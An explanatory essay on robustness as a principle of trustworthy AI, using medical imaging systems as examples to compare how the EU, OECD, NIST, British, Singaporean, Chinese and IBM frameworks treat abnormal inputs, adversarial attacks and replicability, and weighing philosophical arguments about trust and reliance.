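# Robustness as a Principle of Trustworthy AI

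## What does it mean for an AI system to be robust?

An AI system is robust if a specified aspect of its behaviour stays stable, within a specified tolerance, under a specified range of changes. In policy, "trustworthy AI" means AI that meets a published list of principles. Governments and standards bodies include robustness in these lists, usually alongside transparency, fairness and accountability. The principle requires a system to cope with abnormal inputs, withstand deliberate attacks, and give replicable output within its intended use.

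### A system that flags chest X-rays

Radiology departments often read images in order of arrival, so an X-ray with a possible tumour can wait behind many normal ones. A flagging system checks each image as it comes in and moves the suspicious ones forward. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* compared an AI-sorted list with reading in order of arrival.

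*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of qXR, a product that prioritises chest X-rays, in five hospital trusts of England's National Health Service. The hospitals masked the patient's identity on each image and sent it to a cloud server, where the AI model, the trained component, checked it for 29 kinds of abnormality. The marked-up image went back to the hospital's archive, and on randomly chosen days the software also flagged suspicious cases in the radiologists' worklist. The AI system is the model together with its data inputs, interface, safeguards and other software.

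The distinction matters in practice because a model can work as intended without helping the patient. Across 93,326 X-rays, the alerts cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34. But the median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without them, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not change significantly. Woznitza and colleagues suspect that the hospitals lacked the capacity to report the X-rays immediately and arrange follow-up tests.

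A system's intended use is the purpose, users and conditions that its provider specifies. The qXR trial included only adults and frontal chest X-rays, and staff learned to treat the system as an aid to their own decisions. If a provider specifies those limits, a side-view X-ray of a child's chest falls outside the intended use.

Developers build a model from labelled examples, here X-rays paired with the right answers. They fit the model to some of these examples, the training data, and hold back others, the test data, to estimate how often the finished model is right. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that the test data support a statistical guarantee only if the developers never use them to choose between models. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the success rate measured on N randomly drawn test images differs from the true accuracy by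 more than ε is at most 2exp(−2Nε²). With 1,000 images and a margin of five percentage points, this bound is about 1.3%.

"True accuracy" in that guarantee means accuracy on new images from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of patients, machines and working habits. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Under such a shift the guarantee no longer holds, and testing on more images from the old source does not restore it. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, describes a pneumonia model that relied on irrelevant details such as hooks at the edges of the X-rays. The model scores well on test images that contain the same details, so a high score does not reveal the problem.

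### The three demands

An abnormal input is unlike those the developers used to build and test the system, but nobody designed it to cause an error. For example, a hospital's new scanner may produce images with a different contrast. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that Google's mammography system marked 10.9% of women for recall (further tests) when their images came from a newer Hologic machine, and 6.3% when they came from an older one. The two groups of women may also have differed, so the machine may not explain the whole gap. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that giving each of three machines its own threshold, the score above which the software flags a mammogram, cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

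An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of a system's inputs, training data or model to make it misbehave. For example, someone with access to an image file could hide a nodule, a small round spot that may be cancer, by changing the pixels too slightly for a radiologist to notice but enough that the model no longer flags the image. Freiesleben and Grote cite an attack with the opposite effect, in which invisible noise led a model to classify moles as malignant. The size of a change doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is, because an attacker chooses changes that cause errors. A new scanner may alter every pixel, but those changes aren't selected to exploit the model's weaknesses.

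Replicability fails when a system gives different answers for the same X-ray. Repeatability means getting the same result again from the same system and set-up, while reproducibility means getting it from an independent team or a rebuilt system. In *Quantitative estimation of pleural effusion volume on chest radiography*, a general-purpose AI model estimated the amount of fluid around patients' lungs. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, the consistency of its estimates was 0.99 within a session and 0.88 between sessions. Two radiologists scored 0.87 and 0.91 for the consistency of their own estimates, so the model's lower score was about the same as theirs.

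### Other principles, and the documents that contain them

Transparency means disclosing what a system is, how its makers built and tested it, and where it fails. A hospital should be able to learn, for example, that an X-ray model missed a quarter of nodules in testing. Explainability is the ability to give understandable reasons for an output. A box around a suspicious shadow only partly explains the model's output, because it shows where the model found something but not why. Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats people or groups. A model would be unfair if it missed more tumours in women than in men when the tumours were equally visible. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must answer for a system's behaviour and put right the harm it does. According to *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards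 and Technology (NIST), accountability presupposes transparency.

A principle states an aim but does not bind anyone by itself. A voluntary risk framework turns principles into advice. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, is now revising it, and describes it as "intended for voluntary use". A law imposes duties. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, requires providers to design high-risk systems for an appropriate level of robustness, but *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act contains no metrics or thresholds for this. Expert bodies set such details in technical standards, which specify terms, test methods and requirements. Companies are generally free to ignore a standard, but they have a reason to follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, because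 doing so creates a presumption of compliance with the law it covers.

### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

"The X-ray system is robust" is an incomplete statement, rather like "the hospital is north". Tamponi and colleagues ask two questions of any such claim: robustness of what, and robustness to what? They build on Freiesleben and Grote, who define robustness as the relative stability of a target under specific interventions on a modifier. The target is whatever should stay stable, and the modifier is whatever changes. A complete claim also needs a domain, the set of changes under consideration, and a tolerance, the largest movement in the target that still counts as stable. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M, over a domain D and with tolerance α, if

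d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D.

Here d is the distance between the target's original value and its value after the change. The notation do(M = m) comes from causal statistics and means that someone sets the modifier to m rather than just observing that value. A provider of the X-ray system might fill in the four places as follows (the figures are invented).

| Demand | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
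|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal input | Share of visible nodules that the system flags | X-ray machine | Four named machine models | A loss of 3 percentage points |
| Attack | Share of visible nodules that the system flags | Pixel values in the image file | Changes of up to 1% of the brightness range per pixel | A loss of 10 percentage points |
| Replicability | Flags on a fixed batch of 1,000 images | Occasion on which the system runs | Repeat runs of one software version | One changed flag |

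Whether a system counts as robust can depend on which aspect of its performance is measured. Kelly and colleagues ran the mammography system at 12 screening sites without letting it affect care. At the two services that ran those sites, it initially marked 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, above the target rates, and the researchers had to reset the threshold. Its ranking of cases was much more stable. The area under the curve, which is the probability that a random cancer case scores higher than a random healthy one, was 0.98, the same as on the older data, though the new sample included only 73 cancers.

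The words "for every m in D" make the definition strict, because a single case outside the tolerance breaks the claim. Suppose the X-ray system catches 80% of nodules on machine A, 78% on machine B and 71% on machine C, and the tolerance is five points. The system is robust over a domain of A and B, but not over one that also includes C. If A takes 70% of the images, B 28% and C only 2%, the average is still 79.3%, a drop that few hospitals would notice, even though the system misses 29% of nodules on machine C. Freiesleben and Grote use this strictness to distinguish robustness from uncertainty quantification, which weights each scenario by how likely it is.

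A domain also needs limits. TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a European Defence Agency document, repeats an international standard's definition of robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". No system could meet this definition if it were taken literally. Freiesleben and Grote cite the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that every model's performance drops under some conditions.

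The term "interventions" affects what counts as evidence of robustness. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested one product at an unchanged threshold in four hospitals with different X-ray machines. It detected between 58% and 83% of visible nodules or masses, depending on the hospital. But the hospitals also differed in their patients and rates of disease, and one contributed only eight such cases, so Basar and colleagues do not attribute the variation to any one cause. To isolate the effect of changing the machine, researchers would have to hold everything else fixed, for instance by altering the same patients' images to mimic the new machine.

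Freiesleben and Grote defend causal language against the objection that a model is a mathematical function, so talk of causes adds nothing. They concede that causal language can be more than a purely functional relation needs, but reply that models run on physical equipment, and that only a causal analysis makes sense where real causal dependencies exist. The scanner case seems to support their view.

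A smaller problem is that the distance d, in its ordinary form, treats a sudden improvement as instability. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) adapt the definition so that only a loss of performance beyond the permitted level counts. This works for the share of nodules caught, but it would not work for the number of flags per day, because a jump in either direction disrupts the queue.

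Researchers have not settled on one meaning of robustness. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji et al., 2025) examined 274 studies and found eight concepts of robustness, including robustness to distorted inputs, missing data, wrong training labels, new patient populations and attacks. Two X-ray products could therefore both be called robust without having been tested for any of the same properties.

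### Neighbouring terms

Accuracy is how close a system's outputs are to the truth. A model that misses half of all nodules on every machine is perfectly robust to changes of machine but still useless. Freiesleben and Grote therefore treat decent performance under ordinary conditions as a precondition for any worthwhile analysis of robustness.

In technical usage, generalisation usually means good performance on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. Robustness also covers changes to the distribution. However, NIST gives a single definition for "robustness or generalizability", and many researchers use the term "out-of-distribution generalisation". Freiesleben and Grote consider that term too vague because it does not specify which distributions count or how much loss of performance is acceptable.

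NIST defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. *Robustness*, a reference entry by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, assigns breakdowns in normal operation to reliability and those under harsh conditions to robustness. The two concepts overlap, however. The TAID Working Group includes resistance to attack among its measures of reliability, and the demand for replicable output concerns ordinary use, where reliability would seem to be the natural word.

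Resilience is mostly about recovery. If the X-ray server crashes on a corrupted file but recovers within a minute, the system is resilient but was not robust during that minute. NIST's wording also covers withstanding the event, and Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues count recovery procedures as part of robustness. The two terms therefore often overlap in official documents.

Safety concerns harm to life, health, property or the environment. A model that misses collapsed lungs equally often on every machine is stable but dangerous, while a fragile model may do little harm if a radiologist promptly reads every image anyway. Security covers unauthorised access and use, including the theft of patient records. Such a theft can happen even when every flag the model raises is correct. A doctored X-ray is a problem of both security and robustness, though the EU's AI Act lists cybersecurity and robustness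 as separate requirements.

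## Which frameworks make robustness a principle, and what do they ask for?

Two documents from spring 2019 did much to establish robustness as a principle of AI policy. One came from an expert group advising the European Commission, the other from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Many later frameworks resemble these documents but put the three demands under different headings, and most leave out replicability.

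### The EU expert group's guidelines

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people from universities, companies and civil society, wrote the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group held that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. It meant "robust" socially as well as technically, so a system should also suit the setting in which people use it. On that reading, an X-ray system with very stable output could still fall short of robustness if the hospital had no staff free to act on the scans it flagged.

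The guidelines then set out seven requirements, one of which is "technical robustness and safety". It has four parts.

- Resilience to attack and security: developers should protect the system against people who tamper with its data, its model, or the software and hardware it runs on.
- Fallback plan and general safety: when something goes wrong, the system might switch from a statistical procedure to fixed rules, or wait for a human operator before continuing.
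- Accuracy: the system should make correct judgements and, where occasional errors are unavoidable, indicate how likely they are.
- Reliability and reproducibility: the system should work properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations, and an experiment with it should give the same behaviour when someone repeats it under the same conditions.

The requirement covers all three demands, with abnormal inputs under reliability. It also includes accuracy, which makes it broader than robustness in the strict sense.

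The guidelines use "reproducibility" to mean something closer to repeatability, since the conditions stay the same. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) had set a harder test, that independent evaluators should be able to confirm and reproduce a system's results. For the X-ray system, the final wording means that a hospital can run the same images through the same software and get the same flags, while the draft wording meant that an outside laboratory should be able to reproduce them.

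The draft also had ten requirements instead of seven, and it listed robustness and safety separately. After a public consultation drew more than 500 comments, the final version combined them. Putting both under one heading makes it easier to present evidence of stability as if it were evidence of safety.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) turned the requirements into a checklist, after organisations piloted an earlier version and sent comments. The checklist moves fallback plans next to reliability and reproducibility, and gives general safety its own heading. Developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) fill it in themselves, and there is no pass mark. They consider, for example, whether an attacker could poison the training data by planting corrupted examples in it, and whether they have tested their fallback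 plans. Unlike the later AI Act, the guidelines and the checklist are not legally binding.

### What the OECD moved in 2024

Ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019, about six weeks after the EU guidelines appeared. More than 50 experts helped prepare it, and it was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but governments that adhere to one make a political commitment to do their best to implement it. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20 welcomed a set of principles drawn from the text, which gave it standing with governments outside the OECD, including those of China and India.

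The OECD AI Principles cover robustness in Principle 1.4, "Robustness, security and safety". The 2019 version asked that AI systems function appropriately "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions" throughout their lifecycle, without posing unreasonable safety risks. It also called for systematic risk management and traceability, meaning records of the datasets, processes and decisions behind a system.

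In May 2024 the OECD revised the Recommendation. It kept five principles but moved both of those paragraphs out of robustness and into accountability.

| Provision | 2019 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate functioning in normal and adverse conditions | 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | 1.4, with security risks added to safety risks |
| Traceability | 1.4 | 1.5 Accountability |
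| Systematic risk management | 1.4 | 1.5, with a longer list of risks |
| Means to override, repair or decommission a harmful system | Absent | 1.4 |
| Means to bolster information integrity | Absent | 1.4 |
| Safeguards against misuse and use outside the intended purpose | Absent as an explicit provision | 1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values |

The OECD explained the move by calling accountability "the most appropriate principle for these concepts". The wording also shows that the purpose of traceability changed. In the 2019 text, as it stood until the revision, the traceability paragraph opens with "To this end", which refers to making systems robust, secure and safe. The 2024 paragraph opens with the same words, but there they refer to making AI actors accountable. An AI actor, in the OECD's terms, is an organisation or individual that plays an active part in a system's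 lifecycle.

This mostly seems the better arrangement, because a log of which software version read which X-ray lets someone find out later why the flags changed but does not make them steadier. However, the log also matters for replicability, since nobody can repeat a run without knowing which version produced it, and Principle 1.4 no longer contains that link.

The additions to Principle 1.4 relate to robustness in different ways. A means of overriding a system is a fallback for when robustness has failed, much like the EU group's fallback plan. Information integrity fits less easily under robustness because it concerns false and misleading content, and a stable model can still produce the same convincing falsehood every time. The OECD added it to the robustness principle as part of its response to the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

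Neither version names adversarial attacks, although the words "misuse" and "secure" clearly cover attackers. Neither mentions reproducibility, so a system could meet Principle 1.4 while giving different answers to the same question, as long as it functioned appropriately each time.

### NIST's framework and its successor

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and includes robustness, along with accuracy, under one of them, "valid and reliable". NIST's diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics, and NIST calls it a necessary condition of trustworthiness.

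The definition comes from an international technical specification, which describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". This is a more realistic aim than the European defence document's "any circumstances", but it doesn't specify which circumstances count. NIST adds that a robust system should also limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting, including uses its makers did not anticipate. If a hospital sent the X-ray system a side view of a child's chest, nobody would expect an accurate reading, but by NIST's standard the system should still limit the harm, perhaps by rejecting the image.

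NIST puts deliberate attacks under another characteristic, "secure and resilient". It cites adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker has altered to cause an error), data poisoning, and the theft of models or training data. NIST also says that resilience "relates to robustness" and extends to adversarial use. The division matches the way many organisations work, with data scientists responsible for a model's performance and a security team responsible for its defences, but it can leave gaps in testing. A hospital that splits the work this way, for example, has to decide who tests the model on doctored X-rays.

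The seven characteristics do not include replicability. The closest is reliability, but a model could meet a requirement to catch 80% of nodules on both Monday and Tuesday while flagging different patients from the same group. It would count as reliable, though a patient flagged only on Monday would have reason to object. The framework also requires repeatable test procedures, but that requirement applies to how people test the system, not to the system's output.

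NIST leaves the choice of metrics and threshold values to human judgement. It warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict, and asks organisations to document how far a system's results hold beyond the conditions in which it was developed. This is a useful list of things to examine for an organisation that doesn't know where to start, but a buyer can't use it to determine whether a particular product is robust enough.

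In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to revise the 2023 text by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's account of robustness covers none of these topics, so the instruction gave no reason to change it. But the instruction did put the United States at odds with the OECD, which had added information integrity to its robustness principle 14 months earlier.

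On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that American agencies now use loosely, not only for machines far more capable than people. The OCC (2026), a federal bank regulator, applies it to the AI that banks use for credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The illustration accompanying NIST's draft shows the same four activities as version 1.0, which are govern, map, measure and manage. The 2023 text remains the latest finished version until NIST completes the revision.

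In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a separate update on attacks, a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and ways to mitigate them, with comments due by 18 December. The draft focuses on agentic systems, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. It sorts attacks by the learning method, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This shared vocabulary could help with the problem the 2023 framework leaves open, because a claim that a system withstands attacks means little without a description of the attacker.

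### Britain, Singapore, China and IBM

The British government set out five principles in its white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), beginning with "safety, security and robustness". It gave the principles no statutory force and left existing regulators to apply them, so the medicines regulator would interpret robustness for X-ray software and the financial regulator would interpret it for credit scoring. A 2022 policy paper had one principle for the safe use of AI and another for making AI technically secure and ensuring that it functions as designed. The white paper combined the two, much as the EU group had combined robustness with safety.

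Under the British principle, systems should function in a robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycle, and people should continually identify, assess and manage the risks. This makes risk management part of robustness, as it was in the OECD's text until 2024. The white paper also says that systems should work reliably as intended and that developers should build in resilience to security threats, but it does not call for replicable output.

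Singapore's AI Verify, which the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in 2022, separates robustness from related principles more finely than any of the other frameworks. Its 11 principles include safety, security, robustness, and repeatability or reproducibility as four separate principles. Robustness means that a system still functions when it meets unexpected inputs. AI Verify is a testing framework with software, so a company can test its model instead of just declaring support for a principle.

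However, the software tests only robustness, fairness and explainability. For the other principles, including repeatability, the company answers questions about its processes and supplies documents as evidence. A company could therefore satisfy the repeatability principle with good records, without anyone running the model twice. AI Verify sets no pass mark, and its makers state that it cannot guarantee that a tested system is free from risk.

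China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2024 by the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists poor robustness among the risks that arise from models and algorithms, but does not make robustness a principle. Its principles concern the style of regulation, such as prudence, agility and international cooperation. According to the committee, deep neural networks, the layered models behind most modern AI, are vulnerable to changing environments and malicious interference because they are large and non-linear. In a non-linear model, the output does not change in proportion to the input, so a small alteration can have a large effect. The framework lists adversarial attack as a separate risk.

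The Chinese framework's focus on risks rather than principles may matter less than it seems, because it pairs those risks with countermeasures. One countermeasure is for developers to improve robustness through secure development standards, which is close in practice to the guidance in the Western texts. TC260 issued a second version of the framework in September 2025.

Companies have also written their own lists. IBM names five pillars of trustworthy AI: explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. It describes robust AI as able to handle exceptional conditions, such as abnormal inputs or malicious attacks, without causing unintentional harm. This description covers two of the three demands and omits replicability. IBM's researchers also created the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library for attacking and defending models, which Singapore adopted for the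 early version of AI Verify. The library has arguably done more than IBM's description to make the principle usable, because a tester who runs it has to choose an attack and a size of change.

### Where each text puts the three demands

| Framework | Abnormal inputs | Deliberate attacks | Replicable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2019 | Technical robustness and safety | Technical robustness and safety | Technical robustness and safety |
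| OECD, 2024 version | Robustness, security and safety, as "adverse conditions" | Robustness, security and safety, as misuse and security risks | Not covered |
| NIST, 2023 | Valid and reliable | Secure and resilient | Not covered |
| British white paper, 2023 | Safety, security and robustness | Safety, security and robustness | Not covered |
| AI Verify, 2022 | Robustness | Security, and the tests for robustness | Repeatability or reproducibility |
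| Chinese framework, 2024 | Risk of poor robustness | Risks of poor robustness and of adversarial attack | Not covered |
| IBM's pillars | Robustness | Robustness | Not covered |

Every framework in the table covers abnormal inputs and attacks in some form. Only the EU group and Singapore explicitly demand replicability, and only the EU group treats it as part of robustness. An account of robustness that includes all three demands is therefore based on the EU text alone.

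The seven texts also agree less on the first two columns than they appear to. None of them specifies a domain or a tolerance, so the X-ray provider with the invented figures could cite any of them in support of its table, and so could a competitor that tolerated three times the loss.

### Surveys of principles, and lists without robustness

By 2019, many organisations had published AI principles. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), collected 84 documents and sorted their contents into 11 principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

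Robustness was not one of the 11. The researchers put safety and security under non-maleficence, together with calls to prevent discrimination, violations of privacy and bodily harm. The figure of 60 therefore doesn't measure support for robustness, since a document could be in that group for its objection to autonomous weapons without addressing whether a model still works on images from a new scanner.

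*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 prominent documents and found eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all the documents, privacy and accountability in 97%, transparency and explainability in 94%, and safety and security in 81%. The safety and security theme overlaps a good deal with robustness because it included predictability and resistance to outside interference. The paper put replicability under accountability, with verifiability. Outsiders can check a result if they can repeat it, a rationale similar to that of the OECD's later decision on traceability.

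The rise from 60 of 84 documents (71%) to 81% is not good evidence of a trend, because the two teams chose different documents and defined their categories differently. Fjeld and colleagues also picked theirs for prominence and variety rather than at random. Both counts predate the frameworks from NIST, Britain, Singapore and China. The counts are good evidence of what people were writing around 2019 and of how often they treated robustness as part of another principle.

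Some influential lists have no robustness principle. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) reduces 47 principles from six documents to beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. The first four come from bioethics. The fifth, explicability, requires systems to be intelligible and people to be accountable for them. Security comes under non-maleficence, and robustness failures, such as a model missing tumours after a change of scanner, presumably would too.

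The EU group, which included Floridi, adopted the same five principles as the ethical foundation of its 2018 draft. It put robustness one level down, among the requirements that developers must meet to honour those principles. In the final version, the group kept four principles and linked technical robustness most closely to the prevention of harm. Robustness is a means to an ethical end in this scheme, which would explain why a list only of ends leaves it out.

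Other frameworks include some of the same requirements under different names. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which 193 countries adopted, has a principle of "safety and security" that covers unwanted harms and vulnerability to attack. Microsoft's six principles include "reliability and safety". A search for "robustness" would miss both texts but find the Chinese framework, which uses the word to name a danger.

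## Why should trust in an AI system depend on its robustness?

The frameworks make robustness a condition of trustworthy AI with little explanation of why. The EU guidelines do not even define trustworthiness, as Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out in *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (2023). At least four arguments support making trust depend on robustness, though they don't all support the same kind of robustness.

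### Preventing harm

1. People come to harm when a system they rely on fails.
2. A system that is not robust can easily fail, even if it has rarely failed so far.
3. People should not trust a system that could easily fail and harm them.

Therefore, people should not trust a system that can harm them unless it is robust.

The case for basing trust on robustness depends mostly on the claim that a system can be untrustworthy if it could easily fail, even if it usually succeeds. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, defends this claim with the example of a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump because of a design flaw. He calls its opening "unsafe", meaning that it could easily have gone wrong, and thinks a high success rate does not make up for this. He makes the same complaint about generative AI, which usually gives accurate answers but can easily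 produce false ones, including references to sources that don't exist. Users can still learn from its answers if they check them, but they don't gain knowledge by simply trusting them. Pritchard gives no error rates for particular models, so his argument depends on the kind of error rather than its frequency.

Near-failures matter mainly as a warning that a system could fail under other conditions, and it isn't obvious that they matter in themselves. A skydiver choosing between two parachutes that each fail once in 100 jumps might not care that one of them nearly fails on the other 99. But a colder day or a badly packed bag could turn those near-failures into failures, and the 99% success rate may not apply in those conditions.

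Pritchard notes that skydivers carry a second parachute, which makes the landing safe without improving the first. A radiologist who reads every X-ray is a similar backup for a fragile model. The argument therefore supports robustness in the model and its backups taken together, and not always in the model itself. How much robustness is needed also depends on the stakes. Grote and colleagues tie the acceptable loss of accuracy to how serious the errors would be, so a film recommender needs little robustness.

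### Relying on test results

1. The main reason to rely on a new system is that it did well in tests.
2. Test results justify reliance only if the performance carries over to actual use.
3. Conditions of use differ from test conditions, and performance carries over only if the system is robust to the differences.

Therefore, test results justify reliance only if the system is robust to those differences.

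This is probably the best of the four arguments, since it doesn't depend on assumptions about harm or attackers. Conditions can change quickly. For example, Grote and colleagues note that many early symptoms of COVID-19 lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. They add that researchers have techniques for predicting such shifts, but the proofs that these techniques work hold only under simplified conditions.

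If a hospital compared the system with radiologists' readings every week, trust would depend less on robustness, because the system's performance would only have to last until the next check. Similarly, the theory of computational reliabilism justifies trust in a model by its history of correct outputs. Robustness testing is one of the theory's four safeguards, along with formal validation, a record of past use and expert judgement. Grote and colleagues object that the theory assumes a field with settled standards, which new AI systems tend to disrupt.

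Good scores may not be enough to justify trust in a model. Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who judges 950 of 1,000 cases correctly and an AI model that judges 990 correctly. The two disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. Based on accuracy alone, it is better to follow the model. But scores for accuracy and robustness count errors without distinguishing between kinds of error, and a model's errors can be bizarre. The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagines a man called Roger who labels pictures of cubes almost perfectly and then calls one a hippopotamus. The mistake casts doubt on whether Roger understood the other pictures. Bizarre errors are also a practical problem, because colleagues can often anticipate a doctor's near misses but cannot prepare for errors this strange.

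### Facing adversaries

1. Once a system's output affects money or safety, some people gain by making it err.
2. Those people look for the inputs on which it fails, so its record on ordinary inputs is poor evidence of how it will perform against them.
3. Trust requires good evidence about the conditions that a system will actually meet.

Therefore, a system in such a setting deserves trust only if there is evidence that it is robust to attack.

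Suppose a system errs on one input in 10,000. An ordinary user will rarely see a mistake, but someone who submits 10,000 random inputs has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and a methodical search may need far fewer. This argument for robustness applies only where an adversary has a motive to attack the system and a way to do it. A bank has more reason to fear doctored loan applications than a hospital has to fear doctored X-rays, and either might do better to restrict access than to make the model more robust.

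People who aren't attacking a system may also change their behavior in response to it. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2025) mentions loan applicants who change their details to suit the model that assesses them, which changes the population the model has to judge. The model's output should change for an applicant who pays off a debt, because they have become a better risk, but not for one who hides it. The bank therefore needs the model's accuracy, rather than its output, to stay stable.

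### Protecting the other principles

1. A fairness audit, an explanation or a test report describes a system's behaviour at one time, and people rely on the description later.
2. If the behaviour changes unpredictably, the description may no longer be true.

Therefore, the other principles lose their value without robustness.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of disease among older people, the provider retrained the model overnight for about a month, changed its fairness constraints and added a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers made further changes. The explanations became too circular to help doctors talk to families, and some clinicians stopped trusting the system. A test of accuracy alone would have missed these problems because the system's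 accuracy stayed stable.

The conclusion is too strong, though. Accountability matters more when a system behaves unpredictably, and an honest report that its output varies is still useful. The triage system also changed because people kept modifying it, so reassessing it after each major update might have helped more than making the model more robust.

### Trust and reliance

Some philosophers object to the word "trust" in these arguments. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces their objection to Annette Baier's 1986 distinction between trusting a person, who can betray us, and merely relying on a thing, which can only disappoint us.

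Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies the distinction between reliance and trust to AI. On his account, to trust someone is to have confidence in them, believe them competent, be vulnerable to what they do, risk betrayal, and expect them to act from goodwill or a sense of obligation. People can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it. But it cannot betray them, because it has no goodwill and cannot take responsibility. In an example Ryan borrows, the women who work for a sexist employer can rely on him without trusting him, because he treats them well only for fear of legal sanctions.

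Ryan's practical worry is that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He made the argument in a 2019 article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

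Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that machines do have obligations of a kind. A heart should pump blood because that is its function, and a diagnostic system should detect disease for the same reason. On their account, an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it tends to do what it is for, in the way its designers intended. They borrow an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, in which a colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day. The others can predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but they have no right to complain if he doesn't. A user does have grounds for complaint if a diagnostic system fails to detect disease. This answers the point about betrayal only if a justified complaint amounts to betrayal, which Ryan would deny.

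This dispute matters less for robustness than it seems to, because all four arguments still hold if "rely on" replaces "trust". Ryan accepts that people can rely on AI, and he treats its competence as a question of technical robustness. Pritchard similarly denies that generative AI is a candidate for the trust people place in each other, but holds that even relying on it requires safety. The objection does, however, shift the obligation to the system's provider, who must make the system robust and answer for it if it fails.

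The definition of trust also affects what robustness should lead people to do. The philosopher Thi Nguyen defines trust as an unquestioning attitude, like that of a climber who stops thinking about the rope. This definition can apply to machines, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that nobody who deploys or regulates AI has a right to stop thinking about it. Most people could reasonably take an unquestioning attitude toward a good system of regulation.

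### Systems that are robust and harmful

Metzinger also warned that robust AI would make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically. For example, a face-recognition system used to track dissidents does more harm if it still works in bad light.

Kelp and Simion discuss a milder case, YouTube's recommender, which might be excellent at keeping people watching while it spreads conspiracy theories. They accept that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as someone who reliably carries out a gang's orders is a trustworthy gang member. In their view, the harm is a reason to modify the system or not to use it, but doesn't make the system less trustworthy. Policy documents, by contrast, use "trustworthy AI" to express overall approval, which few officials would give to the recommender.

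The usual reply is that robustness is necessary for trustworthiness but not sufficient, which is why the EU group also required AI to be lawful and ethical. This defends robustness as one requirement among several, but it does not show that robustness is good in itself, and a harmful system is worse if it is robust.

### Is the principle too vague?

Metzinger called the EU guidelines "deliberately vague". According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, the guidelines ended up without red lines, and Metzinger was disappointed with them even though he considered them the best document on the subject. Freiman reports accusations of "ethics washing", which means using ethical language to deflect criticism and regulation without changing behaviour. Robustness is easy to use in this way as long as the frameworks don't specify which changes a system must withstand and how much those changes may affect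 it.

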